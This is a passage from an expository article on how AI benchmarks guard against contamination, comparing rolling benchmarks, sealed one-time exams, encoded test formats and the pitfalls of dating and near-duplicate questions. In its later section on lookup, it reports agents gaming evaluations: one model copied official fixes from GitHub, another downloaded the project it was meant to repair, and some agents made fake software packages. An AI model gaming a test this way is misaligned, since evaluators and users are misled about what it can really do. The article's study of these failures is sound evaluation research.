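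Instead of having engineers review every task for fairness, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the ratings that engineers had given for SWE-bench Verified. On tasks held out from training, the model correctly classified the tests as fair or unfair 67 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for always giving the more common answer. It was right about the clarity of the problem report 79 percent of the time, which is no better than always giving the more common answer. The collection may therefore contain many of the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

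For their leaderboard, Badertdinov and colleagues selected 294 tasks and ran every model five times with the same simple harness. They flag a result if any of the problem reports is older than the model's release. Among the 13 model configurations they tested, only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on newer tasks, solving 31.1 percent of those from January 2025 and 26.7 percent of those from March and April. Each period had little more than 100 tasks, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

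MathArena, run mainly from ETH Zurich, began with mathematics contests. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) evaluated models between a few hours and a few days after each contest. They could start this soon because the contest organisers had already written and checked the problems. Testing more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven contests cost about $2,000 in API fees.

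The team also looked for contamination in the older 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. An easier contest should raise human scores too, so to allow for differences in difficulty, they compared each model with the same human percentile in 2024 and 2025. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 contest than expected from the human results, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher.

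By 2026 the best models had nearly perfect scores on such contests, and MathArena switched to questions from newly posted research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team makes the main set, ArXivMath. GPT-6 Astra reads the abstracts of recent papers and rejects about 95 percent of them. It then extracts questions with a single definite answer from the full text of the rest and checks each question against the paper. A human reviewer corrects or discards the candidates. Each edition takes about $100 in model fees and a day of review, and the team retires it after three months. The August 2026 edition had 57 questions, of which 25 came from papers that had settled an open problem.

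A second set, BrokenArXiv, consists of requests to prove statements that new papers have refuted. A model gets full marks for pointing out that the statement is false and none for claiming a proof. The third, ArXivLean, requires proofs that a computer can verify, and the team renews it every quarter. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol led with an expected score of 80.6 percent across the three sets, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 54.3 percent.

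Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model almost always scores about the same on MathArena editions from before its release as on those from after it. This is good evidence for the rolling design, because it suggests that models have gained little from questions they could have trained on. However, an edition has only about 50 questions, so a gain of a few points could go undetected. Scores also vary for other reasons. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 64.2 percent on the September edition of ArXivMath to 45.7 percent in October, but the other four models in the published comparison also scored lower, so the October questions were probably harder.

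Of these four benchmarks, only LiveCodeBench scores a model solely on questions newer than the model's cutoff. The others use all their current questions and rely on question turnover or warning marks.

| Benchmark | What sets a question's date | How the organisers deal with questions a model may have seen |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Day of the contest | Leave them out of the score |
| LiveBench | Recent source material or a monthly update | Replace about a sixth of all questions per update |
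| SWE-rebench | Day someone reported the bug | Mark the result |
| MathArena | Day of the contest, or month of the research paper | Mark the result and retire old editions |

### Uncheatable Eval and the compression of new text

These benchmarks all need questions with correct answers. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) instead measures how well a model predicts newly published text, so almost any new text can serve as a test. The method also suits base models, which often do badly on ordinary tests because they can't follow the instructions.

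A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A technique called arithmetic coding can use these probabilities to compress a text, and anyone with the same model can then restore the original. A token with probability p takes up −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8 and about ten bits for 1/1,000. The better the model predicts the text, the smaller the file. For a text s made up of the tokens x₁, …, x_T, the ideal length in bits is:

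B(s) = −[log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

Different models divide the same text into different tokens, so a score per token would not allow fair comparisons. Tan and colleagues therefore divide by n(s), the size of the original text in bytes:

bits per byte = B(s) / n(s)

compression rate = 100 × B(s) / (8 × n(s)) percent

The compression rate is the size of the compressed text as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. Suppose three tokens make up 12 bytes of text and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Encoding them takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. An uncompressed byte takes eight bits, so the compression rate is 6.25 percent. The researchers calculate the compressed length without producing the compressed file. They also leave out the size of the model, although anyone restoring the text would need the model.

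For the published results, the researchers collected 500 samples from July 2026 in each of 14 categories, including news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and program code. They removed near-duplicates and shortened long samples so that every model received the same text. They then scored 80 base models with 0.1 to 36 billion parameters. Google's Gemma-4-31B did best, with an average compression rate of 6.00 percent, or 0.48 bits per byte, and the small SmolLM2-135M did worst, with 11.15 percent. Code was much easier to predict than fiction. Gemma's rate was 3.16 percent for C++ code and 9.17 percent for English fiction.

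Most of the difference between models came from their size. With P as the number of parameters in billions, the best-fitting curve was:

compression rate = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328

This curve accounts for 91.5 percent of the variation. Under it, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters lowers the rate from about 8.5 to 7.0 percent, and no increase in size would bring the rate below 5.3 percent.

Models that compressed scientific papers and code better also tended to score higher on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is some evidence that compression measures a useful ability. But larger models are better at both, which alone would produce a strong correlation.

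The researchers also tested 54 models on longer scientific papers to see how much the preceding text helped them. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with a different architecture, the compression rate fell by 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points between the second kilobyte of a paper and kilobytes 16 to 32.

The results don't show whether models do worse on newer text, because all the samples date from July 2026, with no older text for comparison. They do suggest that an old cutoff is not a large disadvantage. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, compressed the July 2026 news to 8.23 percent of its size. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from 2026, compressed it less, to 8.60 percent, although it did much better on C++ code, with 3.65 percent against Llama 2's 4.66. The mix of text in training probably matters more than its age. To isolate the effect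 of age, researchers would have to score the same models on similar texts from before and after their cutoffs.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that models haven't trained on the benchmark's text. Publication dates and stated training cutoffs may be incomplete, and a model may have seen another copy of the same text. The method also leaves out most commercial chatbots, because it works only for base models and needs the probability of every token, which companies rarely reveal.

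### What organisers gain without a deadline

The most obvious advantage of rolling benchmarks is speed. Balunovic and colleagues had results within days of a contest, whereas the K Prize's result came 134 days after its deadline. Rolling benchmarks can also include closed models, which the K Prize had to exclude. A ranking without closed models is of little use to a customer deciding which model to buy.

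Organisers can also publish their questions, because new ones will soon replace them. The MathArena team releases questions, model outputs and code, so outsiders can check the scoring and report errors. If an edition is faulty or leaks, the damage lasts only until the next edition, a few months at most, whereas a competition that runs once has no later edition to replace it.

For open-weight models, a rolling benchmark can offer the same protection as a freeze. Let R be the day a developer publishes a model's weights. Downloaded copies of those weights can't change, so T ≤ R, and the model can't have trained on questions dated after its release (R < c). Jain and colleagues use the release date when a developer doesn't publish a cutoff, and Badertdinov and colleagues use it throughout.

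However, rolling benchmarks need steady work and money. The MathArena team skipped its July 2026 edition of ArXivMath because it couldn't afford to make and run it. White and colleagues limit their leaderboard to 40 or 50 models to keep monthly testing affordable.

### The reply from advocates of freezing

The first objection is that developers declare their own cutoffs, and outsiders can't check them. Even a date reported honestly can be misleading, as GPT-4's was, because developers keep tuning a model after its main training and may use newer material.

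Organisers can use a model's release date instead of its declared cutoff, but then they lose much of their speed. On the day a model comes out, no question is newer than its release, so organisers must either trust the declared cutoff or wait for new questions, a delay the rolling design was supposed to avoid. In the 2025 results from Balunovic and colleagues, the three leading models, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4, averaged 90 to 91 percent over four contests. All three came out after those contests had taken place. The leaderboard marks such results, but readers most want scores for new models, and those scores come with the weakest guarantee that the model had not seen the questions.

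Developers see new scores every month and can tune their models to the source of a rolling benchmark. This is only a weak argument for freezing, because entrants in a competition can do the same with practice data before the deadline. An experiment by the MathArena team shows that such tuning works. The team used its own question-making software to produce almost 6,000 questions from older research papers, and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on another model's answers. The small model's score rose by 2.8 percentage points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv.

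A more serious problem is that the questions are already public when the model takes the test. Balunovic and colleagues concede that a company could in theory update a closed model between a contest and their evaluation. They consider the risk minimal because companies need much longer than a few days to train on new data. That is a good argument about training, but looking up an answer takes seconds. The answers to ArXivMath questions are in public papers, so the MathArena team runs its tests without internet access. This keeps the model's tools offline, but the team can't see what happens on the company's servers.

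Under the strict rule of Sculley and colleagues, an ArXivMath question counts as leaked before any model takes the test, because the organisers use an OpenAI model to write it. To benefit, OpenAI would have to search its own traffic for the questions, which seems far-fetched when the reward is a place on a university's leaderboard. A contest that offers $1 million has more reason to guard against such cheating.

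## The case for secret questions and one-time exams

Supporters of sealed tests argue that a question can be months old when entries are frozen, as long as nobody who builds or tunes an entry has seen it. Post-deadline data collection requires that the question not exist until after the freeze, while a sealed test requires only that nobody outside a small committee see it until then. Outsiders can often check when a question originated against a public record, such as the date of a bug report, but they usually have to take the committee's word for when it was first shared.

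### The LLM Olympiad proposal

Cruz and Aji, of the AI university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, proposed an "LLM Olympiad" in March 2026. They took the idea from school olympiads, whose organisers prepare the problems in secret, and summed it up as "surprise in content, predictability in rules".

The organisers would begin with a public call for tasks that are difficult for language models, without specifying what kinds they want. Each proposal would explain where the data comes from, how to score the answers and which mistakes the task should expose. A committee would choose and edit the tasks, checking them for overlap with existing material, ambiguities and scoring loopholes. Task writers would normally be barred from entering a model in the same round.

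Entrants would see only a syllabus covering the input and output formats, time and length limits, and the rules on tools and scoring. They would then freeze their models, and the organisers would run every entry through the same harness. Within two to four weeks of the results, the organisers would publish the tasks, scoring code and harness.

The plan's most unusual feature is that the kinds of task are secret too. In TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, participants don't know the test questions but do know what sort of problem to expect, so they can build a system for it. An Olympiad entrant wouldn't know whether to expect logical puzzles or the extraction of facts from accident reports. Collecting data after the deadline doesn't stop developers from tuning a model to the style of the test, but keeping the tasks secret makes this much harder. It also means that the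 exam measures only general preparation. A hospital that wants the best model for summarising patient records would learn more from a test that announces the task and lets developers prepare for it.

Running every entry through one harness stops teams from choosing prompts and settings that raise their own model's score, but a single bug in the harness can distort every score. Cruz and Aji would therefore set the configuration in advance, announce any bug they find, and rerun all the entries after repairing it. They would also ask a few questions twice to see whether a model's answers are stable.

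Cruz and Aji acknowledge that nobody has yet tried their proposal, and that their evidence shows only that contamination and selective reporting are real problems, not that an Olympiad would solve them. They suggest a pilot with 5 to 10 tasks of 100 to 500 questions each. With so few tasks, the ranking could depend heavily on which ones the committee chose. They also concede that sealed questions may resemble text in the training data, that closed models offer weaker assurance, and that good authors may not want to work for an unproven event. Under their suggested schedule, the committee seals the tasks before it invites entries, so the tasks must stay secret for four to six weeks while teams are still improving their models.

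### What a published hash proves

To show that nobody has altered the test, Cruz and Aji would encrypt it and publish a hash of the encrypted archive before scoring. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short string. The common hash function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The organisers publish h = H(A), where A is the encrypted archive, and keep A secret until after the exam. They then release A and its decryption key, and anyone can compute H(A) and check that it matches h.

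Changing a single character of A would almost certainly produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A match therefore shows that the archive existed in this exact form when the organisers published h. They can't have removed a question afterwards because a favoured entry failed it, or changed the answer key to suit that entry. They should also publish a hash of the decryption key, because some encryption methods let someone build a file that decrypts to different contents under different keys.

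The hash doesn't show who has read the questions. If a committee member had sent them to an AI company the day before, the hash would be the same.

### First Proof's three rounds

First Proof is the closest thing to a working sealed exam. Mathematicians use it to test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished research. It ran three rounds of ten problems in 2026. Unlike the proposed Olympiad, it announces the kind of task, which is always to prove a result or settle a question with a proof.

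In the first round, only the answers were secret. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) published ten questions in February and posted encrypted answers on the project's website, to be unlocked about a week later. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system and full internet access. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but didn't verify or grade the submissions.

In the organisers' own tests, AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of these two. For another problem, written by the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, an internet archive held a sketch of the proof from his website, although the models still failed to complete it. So even specialists who were trying to avoid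 contamination missed it in two of the ten problems.

OpenAI believed that six of its ten answers were probably correct, but human mathematicians had given its models feedback during the week. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some solutions almost impossible to check, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work people had done. The organisers therefore decided to run the systems themselves and have experts grade every answer.

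*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new procedure. Problem authors could not share their problems with AI systems, except through a service that promised not to retain data, and could not do paid work for AI companies from March to September. Another expert checked each author's solution. The organisers then ran four systems on rented machines, giving each 24 hours to work on all ten problems with internet access but no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were academic harnesses, programs that call publicly available models many times and check their work.

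Thirty mathematicians graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and two or three read each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning ones the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make without a further check. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

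A secret question can still be close to published work. Richard Schwartz had published a proof about the shortest strip of paper that can form a Möbius band, and he wrote a variant to which his theorem didn't directly apply. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and two of them even reused his labels for the points. The referees were annoyed that the systems used his work without proper credit. The answer hadn't leaked, because the variant was new, but the systems needed much less originality than Schwartz had needed for the original.

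For the third round, in October, the organisers graded correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could now receive a negative score, while a blank or an admittedly partial answer received zero for correctness. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A system with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points, so it should answer only if p is above one half. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined five problems. Three of the five answers it submitted passed, compared with seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten, so on this small sample its caution didn't make its answers more reliable.

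| Round | Longest human proof | Who ran the systems | Grading | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | About 5 pages | Anyone | None | 2 in the organisers' own tests |
| June | 8 pages | The organisers | 30 experts, four grades | 7 by at least one of four systems |
| October | 12 pages | The organisers | About 30 experts, scores from −1 to 1 | 10 by at least one of five systems |

ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly at ETH Zurich, did best in October, solving nine problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, one of its base models, solved seven on its own for $36. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four, and Siege solved three. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. First Proof (2026) concludes that open-weight models lag much further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks. However, only one such system took part, and its harness may partly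 explain the result.

ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be chance. Even if it solved every problem that Astra did and two more, when two equally good systems differ on only two problems, the same system solves both half the time. Comparisons between rounds are no more reliable. First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. The systems very probably improved, since they used newer models, but ten new problems each time can't show by how much.

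### Human contests as ready-made sealed tests

Contests for people already supply new, carefully checked problems that a committee has kept secret. They also supply human scores, which show how hard the problems were. The MathArena team tests models in the days after such contests, but a developer can avoid that delay by running a model during the contest.

NVIDIA used the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, as a one-time exam for its models. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained the models on 22,000 older problems. Before testing on the 2025 contest, the team had to remove its problems and near-copies from the training data. They didn't need to do this for 2026, because their system worked on the problems during the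 two five-hour sessions, before anyone had published them.

Like the human contestants, the system had no internet access and could submit 50 programs per problem. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 candidate programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the partial scores to write better ones. In the fifth, it wrote 1,000 and submitted the ten most promising. It scored 535.4 points out of 600. The best human scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. No AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set. The system had the same time limit as the contestants but more computing power, using up to 760 graphics processors.

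This is strong evidence against contamination, but the run was unofficial and the IOI didn't supervise it, so outsiders have to trust NVIDIA that nobody changed the system or helped it during the run. The margin is also less secure than it looks. Ficek and colleagues later ran a standard version of the system five times on the same problems, and it scored between 495.0 and 545.8. The lowest score would have put it just behind the best human.

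*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that graders at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gave NVIDIA's official entry 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Two model-based graders had credited its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each of those proofs only one point. A team that relied on these model-based graders would have reported too high a score, even though the problems were new.

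The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) runs its sealed contests on Kaggle, where entrants can see scores while a contest is open. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how the company's winning team in the second contest submitted a model every evening and waited five hours for a result on 50 sample problems. A whole-number score from 0 to 50 carries at most log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits of information, so 30 evenings could reveal at most about 170 bits. That is enough to help a team choose between versions of a model, but far too little to reconstruct the problems. Kaggle usually ranks the final entries on a separate portion of the problems, which removes most of the remaining advantage.

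The third AIMO contest offered a larger prize for solving 47 of 50 problems. By 1 December 2025 the leading entry had solved 38, according to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a post from a since-deleted account on a forum for mathematicians. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced another contest, with six IMO-style problems and proofs graded by experts. It admits only models from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, whose developers publish their training data and weights. Outsiders can therefore search that data for similar problems after the contest, which they can't do with most open-weight models.

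### What secrecy saves and what it costs

Organisers of a sealed test can choose what to measure. The K Prize had to use whatever bugs programmers reported and fixed within its collection window, whereas First Proof could select problems for a balance of mathematical fields and difficulty. Organisers of a sealed test also have time to find faulty questions before these affect a ranking. Cruz and Aji cite GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. On a corrected version, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude.

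Results also arrive sooner after the freeze. In its third round, First Proof published results 12 days after testing started on 2 October, compared with 134 days for the K Prize. Choosing the problems took most of August and September, but this happened before the test, so the organisers could still use models that were current in October.

Controlling difficulty can introduce bias, because selecting problems that some models fail puts those models at a disadvantage against any that the organisers didn't try. Before the second round, the organisers tried candidate problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved none of the ten problems the organisers kept. They couldn't try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because OpenAI didn't offer it without data retention. The organisers dropped only two candidates at this stage, both because of results already in the literature, so the effect was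 probably small. But a committee that discarded every problem its trial model solved could make that model look far worse than an equally good rival.

The main drawback is that everyone has to trust the people who know the questions. At least 17 authors, a referee for each of the ten solutions and four editors had access to problems in First Proof's second round before testing. If each of about 30 people had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and most leaks would never reach a model's training data, but each member of a large group has to be very reliable for the group to keep a secret.

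Funding from AI companies can further weaken that trust. Abouzaid and colleagues point to FrontierMath, a private benchmark of several hundred hard mathematics problems. OpenAI funded it and can see some of the problems and solutions. First Proof also accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't use them to pay its editors or directors. It publishes the problems, answers and referee reports after each round, so outsiders can at least check the grading. Cruz and Aji would go further and make separate groups responsible for setting the rules, providing the tasks, running the models and reporting the results.

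Good secret questions also take a long time to write. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might come up with and solve only a few suitable ones a year. First Proof needs ten for every round, along with about 30 experts to grade the answers. The proposed Olympiad would offer public credit, awards and a citable set of tasks to attract authors.

Organisers can use the questions for only one clean exam. Researchers can still learn from them afterwards, but they have to take precautions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used answers from First Proof's second round to test how well models can grade proofs. The researchers blocked the First Proof website and GitHub, and checked which pages the models had visited to make sure the models hadn't found the referees' reports. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical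 Discovery* (2026) describes testing a system called Ansatz on the third round's problems after their release. The researchers ran it offline and had a language model compare its results with the published answers. That comparison covers only what the system claimed to prove, so the grades are weaker evidence than grades from experts who had read the proofs.

### Tests that models can answer but not learn from

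Organisers wouldn't have to keep questions secret if they could publish them in a form that was useless for training. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, proposed such a format in May. They want a transformation φ that turns a plain-text dataset D into φ(D), such that a model M can answer the questions from φ(D) but doesn't improve by training on it. The format has to meet three requirements:

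- Irreversibility: recovering D from φ(D) must be too difficult or too expensive to be worthwhile.
- Equivalence: the model must give about the same answers either way, so M(φ(D)) ≈ M(D).
- Interoperability: it must be possible to convert φ(D) into a form that other models can use.

The proposal relies on how transformers, the design behind most language models, process text. In each layer, a transformer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to draw on earlier ones. Software normally stores these lists in a cache so that the model doesn't have to reread the whole text before writing each new token. For a question of t tokens and a model with L layers, the organisers would publish:

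({K₁…ₜ⁽ˡ⁾, V₁…ₜ⁽ˡ⁾} for l = 1, …, L; hₜ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾; Y)

K and V are the cached keys and values, h is the model's internal state for the last token just before the final layer, and Y is the correct answer in plain text. From h and the cache, the model can calculate the first token of its answer and then continue as usual. Ordinary training teaches the model to predict each token of the question from the ones before it, so it needs those tokens, which the organisers wouldn't publish.

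Probably no format can be both irreversible and equivalent to the text. If a model can answer a question from the cache as well as from the text, it should also be able to follow an added instruction to write the question out, and a developer could then train on the result. A developer could also hold the cached numbers fixed and train the model to produce the published answer. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have reconstructed text from such caches, but reply that these attacks work much less well on many newer models, and suggest adding noise or disguising the numbers. The format could still prevent accidental contamination, because software that collects web text for training wouldn't pick up readable questions, but it offers much less protection against a developer who wants to cheat.

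Interoperability is also unsolved, because one model can't use a cache made by another. Al-Lawati and colleagues would encode the questions with a few widely used models and translate the numbers for the rest. They cite successful translations between models in other settings, but they haven't demonstrated the method on a benchmark. Until someone does, a low score could mean that the model is weak or that the translation is poor. They suggest checking this by giving models old benchmarks in both plain and encoded form and comparing the scores.

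The files would also be large. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the cache for 100,000 tokens is about 50 gigabytes, or roughly 350 megabytes after extreme compression. The format doesn't work for models that aren't transformers, and it is poorly suited to long conversations and to tasks where a model's actions change what it sees next, such as editing and running a program.

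## Whether a later date guarantees an unseen question

Rolling benchmarks and contests that collect questions after the freeze both rely on dates to show that a question is new to the model. But the date on a web page shows only when someone posted the material there, and as Tan and colleagues note, recent publication alone doesn't make a test uncontaminated.

### Four dates for one question

Every question has at least four dates:

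- e, when the underlying event or idea arose
- w, when somebody wrote the question
- p, when the question became public
- a, when an answer first appeared anywhere

The date a question is collected and the date its content first appeared can be years apart. For example, a contest could freeze its entries on 12 March 2025, as the K Prize did, and then test them on a hypothetical calendar library bug that was first described years earlier.

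| Date | What happened | After the freeze? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (e) | A programmer adds a function that mishandles 29 February | No |
| 10 November 2024 (a) | A user corrects two lines in her own copy and posts them on a forum | No |
| 20 March 2025 (w and p) | Another user writes and files a bug report on GitHub | Yes |
| 2 April 2025 | The library's maintainer accepts the same two-line correction | Yes |

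An organiser might accept a software bug as a test question because the bug report and official fix on the library's GitHub page both date from after the submission deadline. But if someone had already described the bug in a forum post, a model with a training cutoff in December 2024 could have trained on that post if it appeared before then.

A fix can also come before its bug report for more routine reasons. Some projects require a report for every change, so a programmer may finish the fix and file the report afterwards. A proposed change can wait for months before anyone files the report it closes. Organisers could estimate how often this happens by sampling their questions and searching for older forum posts, private copies and abandoned proposals.

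The novelty condition given earlier was T ≤ F < c, where c is the moment an item came into being. With the four dates it becomes:

T ≤ F < min(w, a)

The publication date needs no separate condition, because nobody can publish a question before writing it. The underlying idea can be older than the freeze, since the 2021 mistake revealed nothing until somebody noticed it. But organisers usually know only p and the date of the official answer, which are the latest possible values of w and a. The true values may be much earlier.

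A gap between the freeze and the first admissible question helps a little. If organisers accept only bugs reported at least g days after the freeze, any fix written less than g days before the bug was reported also dates from after the freeze. But a gap of a few weeks doesn't exclude an answer that has been on a forum for years.

### Near copies of older questions

A newly worded question can still repeat an older problem. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and reports what it finds, to look for earlier versions of 2025 contest problems. It found similar questions for 8 of the 30 problems in that year's AIME, and for 1 of the 30 in HMMT, another American contest. Most of the older versions were on question-and-answer sites such as Quora and Mathematics Stack Exchange.

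The first AIME problem asked for the number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numerals stand for b + 7 and 9b + 7, and an older Quora question asks for which b b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Both questions require the same calculation. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, so the only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49. Other matches are looser. One uses the same method as the contest problem but different expressions, so a model couldn't simply copy the answer.

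Balunovic and colleagues say that the problems with older versions online are mostly easier ones and don't affect the overall results. That is plausible for the leading models, which would probably have solved these problems anyway. The claim is less convincing for a weak model that solved only a handful of problems, because most of those could be ones with older versions.

For a larger count, researchers need to search a model's training data, which few developers publish. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data behind Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates" of test questions. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example where learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test question. The search covered 1 percent of the data from the model's initial training and all the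 data from its later tuning, about 260 gigabytes in total. Software converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a language model then judged the closest matches for each test question. The researchers found at least one duplicate for 75.9 percent of the problems in a Codeforces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and the search covered only part of the data. This is doubtful for Codeforces, where the judge checked 100 or more candidates per problem and one wrong acceptance was enough to flag a problem. If the judge wrongly accepted 1 percent of unrelated candidates, independently of one another, it would flag 63 percent of problems that had no duplicate. On a hand-checked sample, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent. A stronger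 model then rechecked the positive answers, which must have removed some mistakes, but the remaining error rate would have to be very low for 75.9 percent to be a true minimum. A safer figure is 28.4 percent, the share of problems whose closest match was a duplicate, because the judge could make this mistake only once per problem.

These benchmarks are also older than the model, so some of the duplicates may come from web pages that discuss the test problems themselves. Such pages can't exist for a question written after the freeze, so the duplicate rate for new questions should be lower. It probably won't be zero, because problem setters reuse standard ideas. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a duplicate, which fits what Balunovic and colleagues found in the AIME.

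The same researchers also measured how much duplicates help. They split 250 questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, into two halves and wrote four variants of each question in one half. They then mixed these 500 variants into 10,000 training examples and trained three small models on them. On the other half, whose questions had no variants in the training data, the models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than copies trained on clean data. A freeze does not remove this kind of gain, because the questions that organisers collect afterwards are similar to those in the second half: they are new but come from a source that developers already know.

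The size of the gain is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues chose four variants per 10,000 examples to match their estimate for MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common, but they had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. Part of the gap for Olmo arose because the clean copy's score on the unseen half fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent during training.

Ordinary screening catches few near copies. The best single method that Spiesberger and colleagues tried, a search for matching strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5 percent of the Codeforces duplicates. All seven methods together removed 0.57 percent of the MBPP ones. Comparing texts by meaning works better but requires the training data. Contest organisers usually have to search the web instead, as Balunovic and colleagues did, and can find only pages that are still online.

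### Questions that contain their answers

A question can meet the date condition and still contain its answer. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 SWE-bench tasks that GPT-4, running in a harness called SWE-Agent, had solved with all tests passing. In 82 of them, or 32.67 percent, the bug report or the comments below it already contained the solution. One report for SymPy, a mathematics library, included the exact code needed. The share was about the same in SWE-bench Verified, at 37 of 112 solved tasks, so the engineers' review of that version hadn't removed the problem.

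Aleithan and colleagues then built a newer set, SWE-bench+, from 548 reports filed between November 2023 and August 2024, after the stated cutoffs of the models to be tested. They still had to read the reports and discard those that contained a clear solution, because people who report a bug often know how to fix it. Leaving out the comments would remove some of these solutions, but not the ones in the report itself.

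It is also unclear when a helpful description gives away the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended and then dropped. An automated audit flagged instructions that seemed to reveal the solution. Engineers checked the flags, rejected 26 of them and corrected 18 tasks. One instruction had told the model which block of code to change in which function, and the corrected version describes only how the program should behave.

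Users may not mind test questions that suggest a fix, because real bug reports often do the same. A model that can apply the suggestion is useful, but its score on these questions is weak evidence of whether it can find a fix on its own.

### Later training, lookup and backtests

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, raise the same objection to stated cutoffs as the advocates of freezing, but they don't measure how often companies train past those dates. Freezing a copy of the model removes the problem, whereas waiting longer without a freeze leaves the company free to keep training.

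Looking up answers during a test is a separate and common problem. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model solved 351 tasks after copying official solutions word for word from GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the drop, but a loss of about a third is too large to dismiss. Other models look up answers less often. With an open internet connection, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those 32 it downloaded the project it was meant to fix.

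The answer can also be in the files that organisers supply. Programmers keep a project's past versions together with its current code, so an organiser who copies the project after the fix may give the model the fix, even if the model is disconnected from the internet. Dan and colleagues removed the past versions from every task and allowed each agent to connect only to its own language model. Some agents that could no longer download a missing software package made a fake one, so the team graded every solution in a fresh copy of the project.

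Dan and colleagues point out that isolating a model stops it from retrieving answers but not from reproducing answers it learned in training. A contest that collects its questions after the deadline therefore needs to both isolate the models and freeze them by the deadline.

In a backtest, a researcher tests a model's forecasting by asking it to predict a past event as if it had not happened yet. This lets researchers score hundreds of forecasts in a day instead of waiting months for events to happen, but information from after the supposed date of a prediction can get into the data. Sculley and colleagues list these "future data leaks" among the faults that have occurred in Kaggle contests.

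In a backtest, information about the outcome can leak in at least three ways. The model may have trained on news reports of the outcome. If it can search the web, a filter for old pages may let through a page that somebody has since updated. And the researcher may have chosen the question because of what happened. For example, somebody who reads in December that a company's chief executive resigned in May may ask whether that executive will leave by June, but is unlikely to ask about hundreds of others who stayed. A model could then score well by predicting that unusual things will happen.

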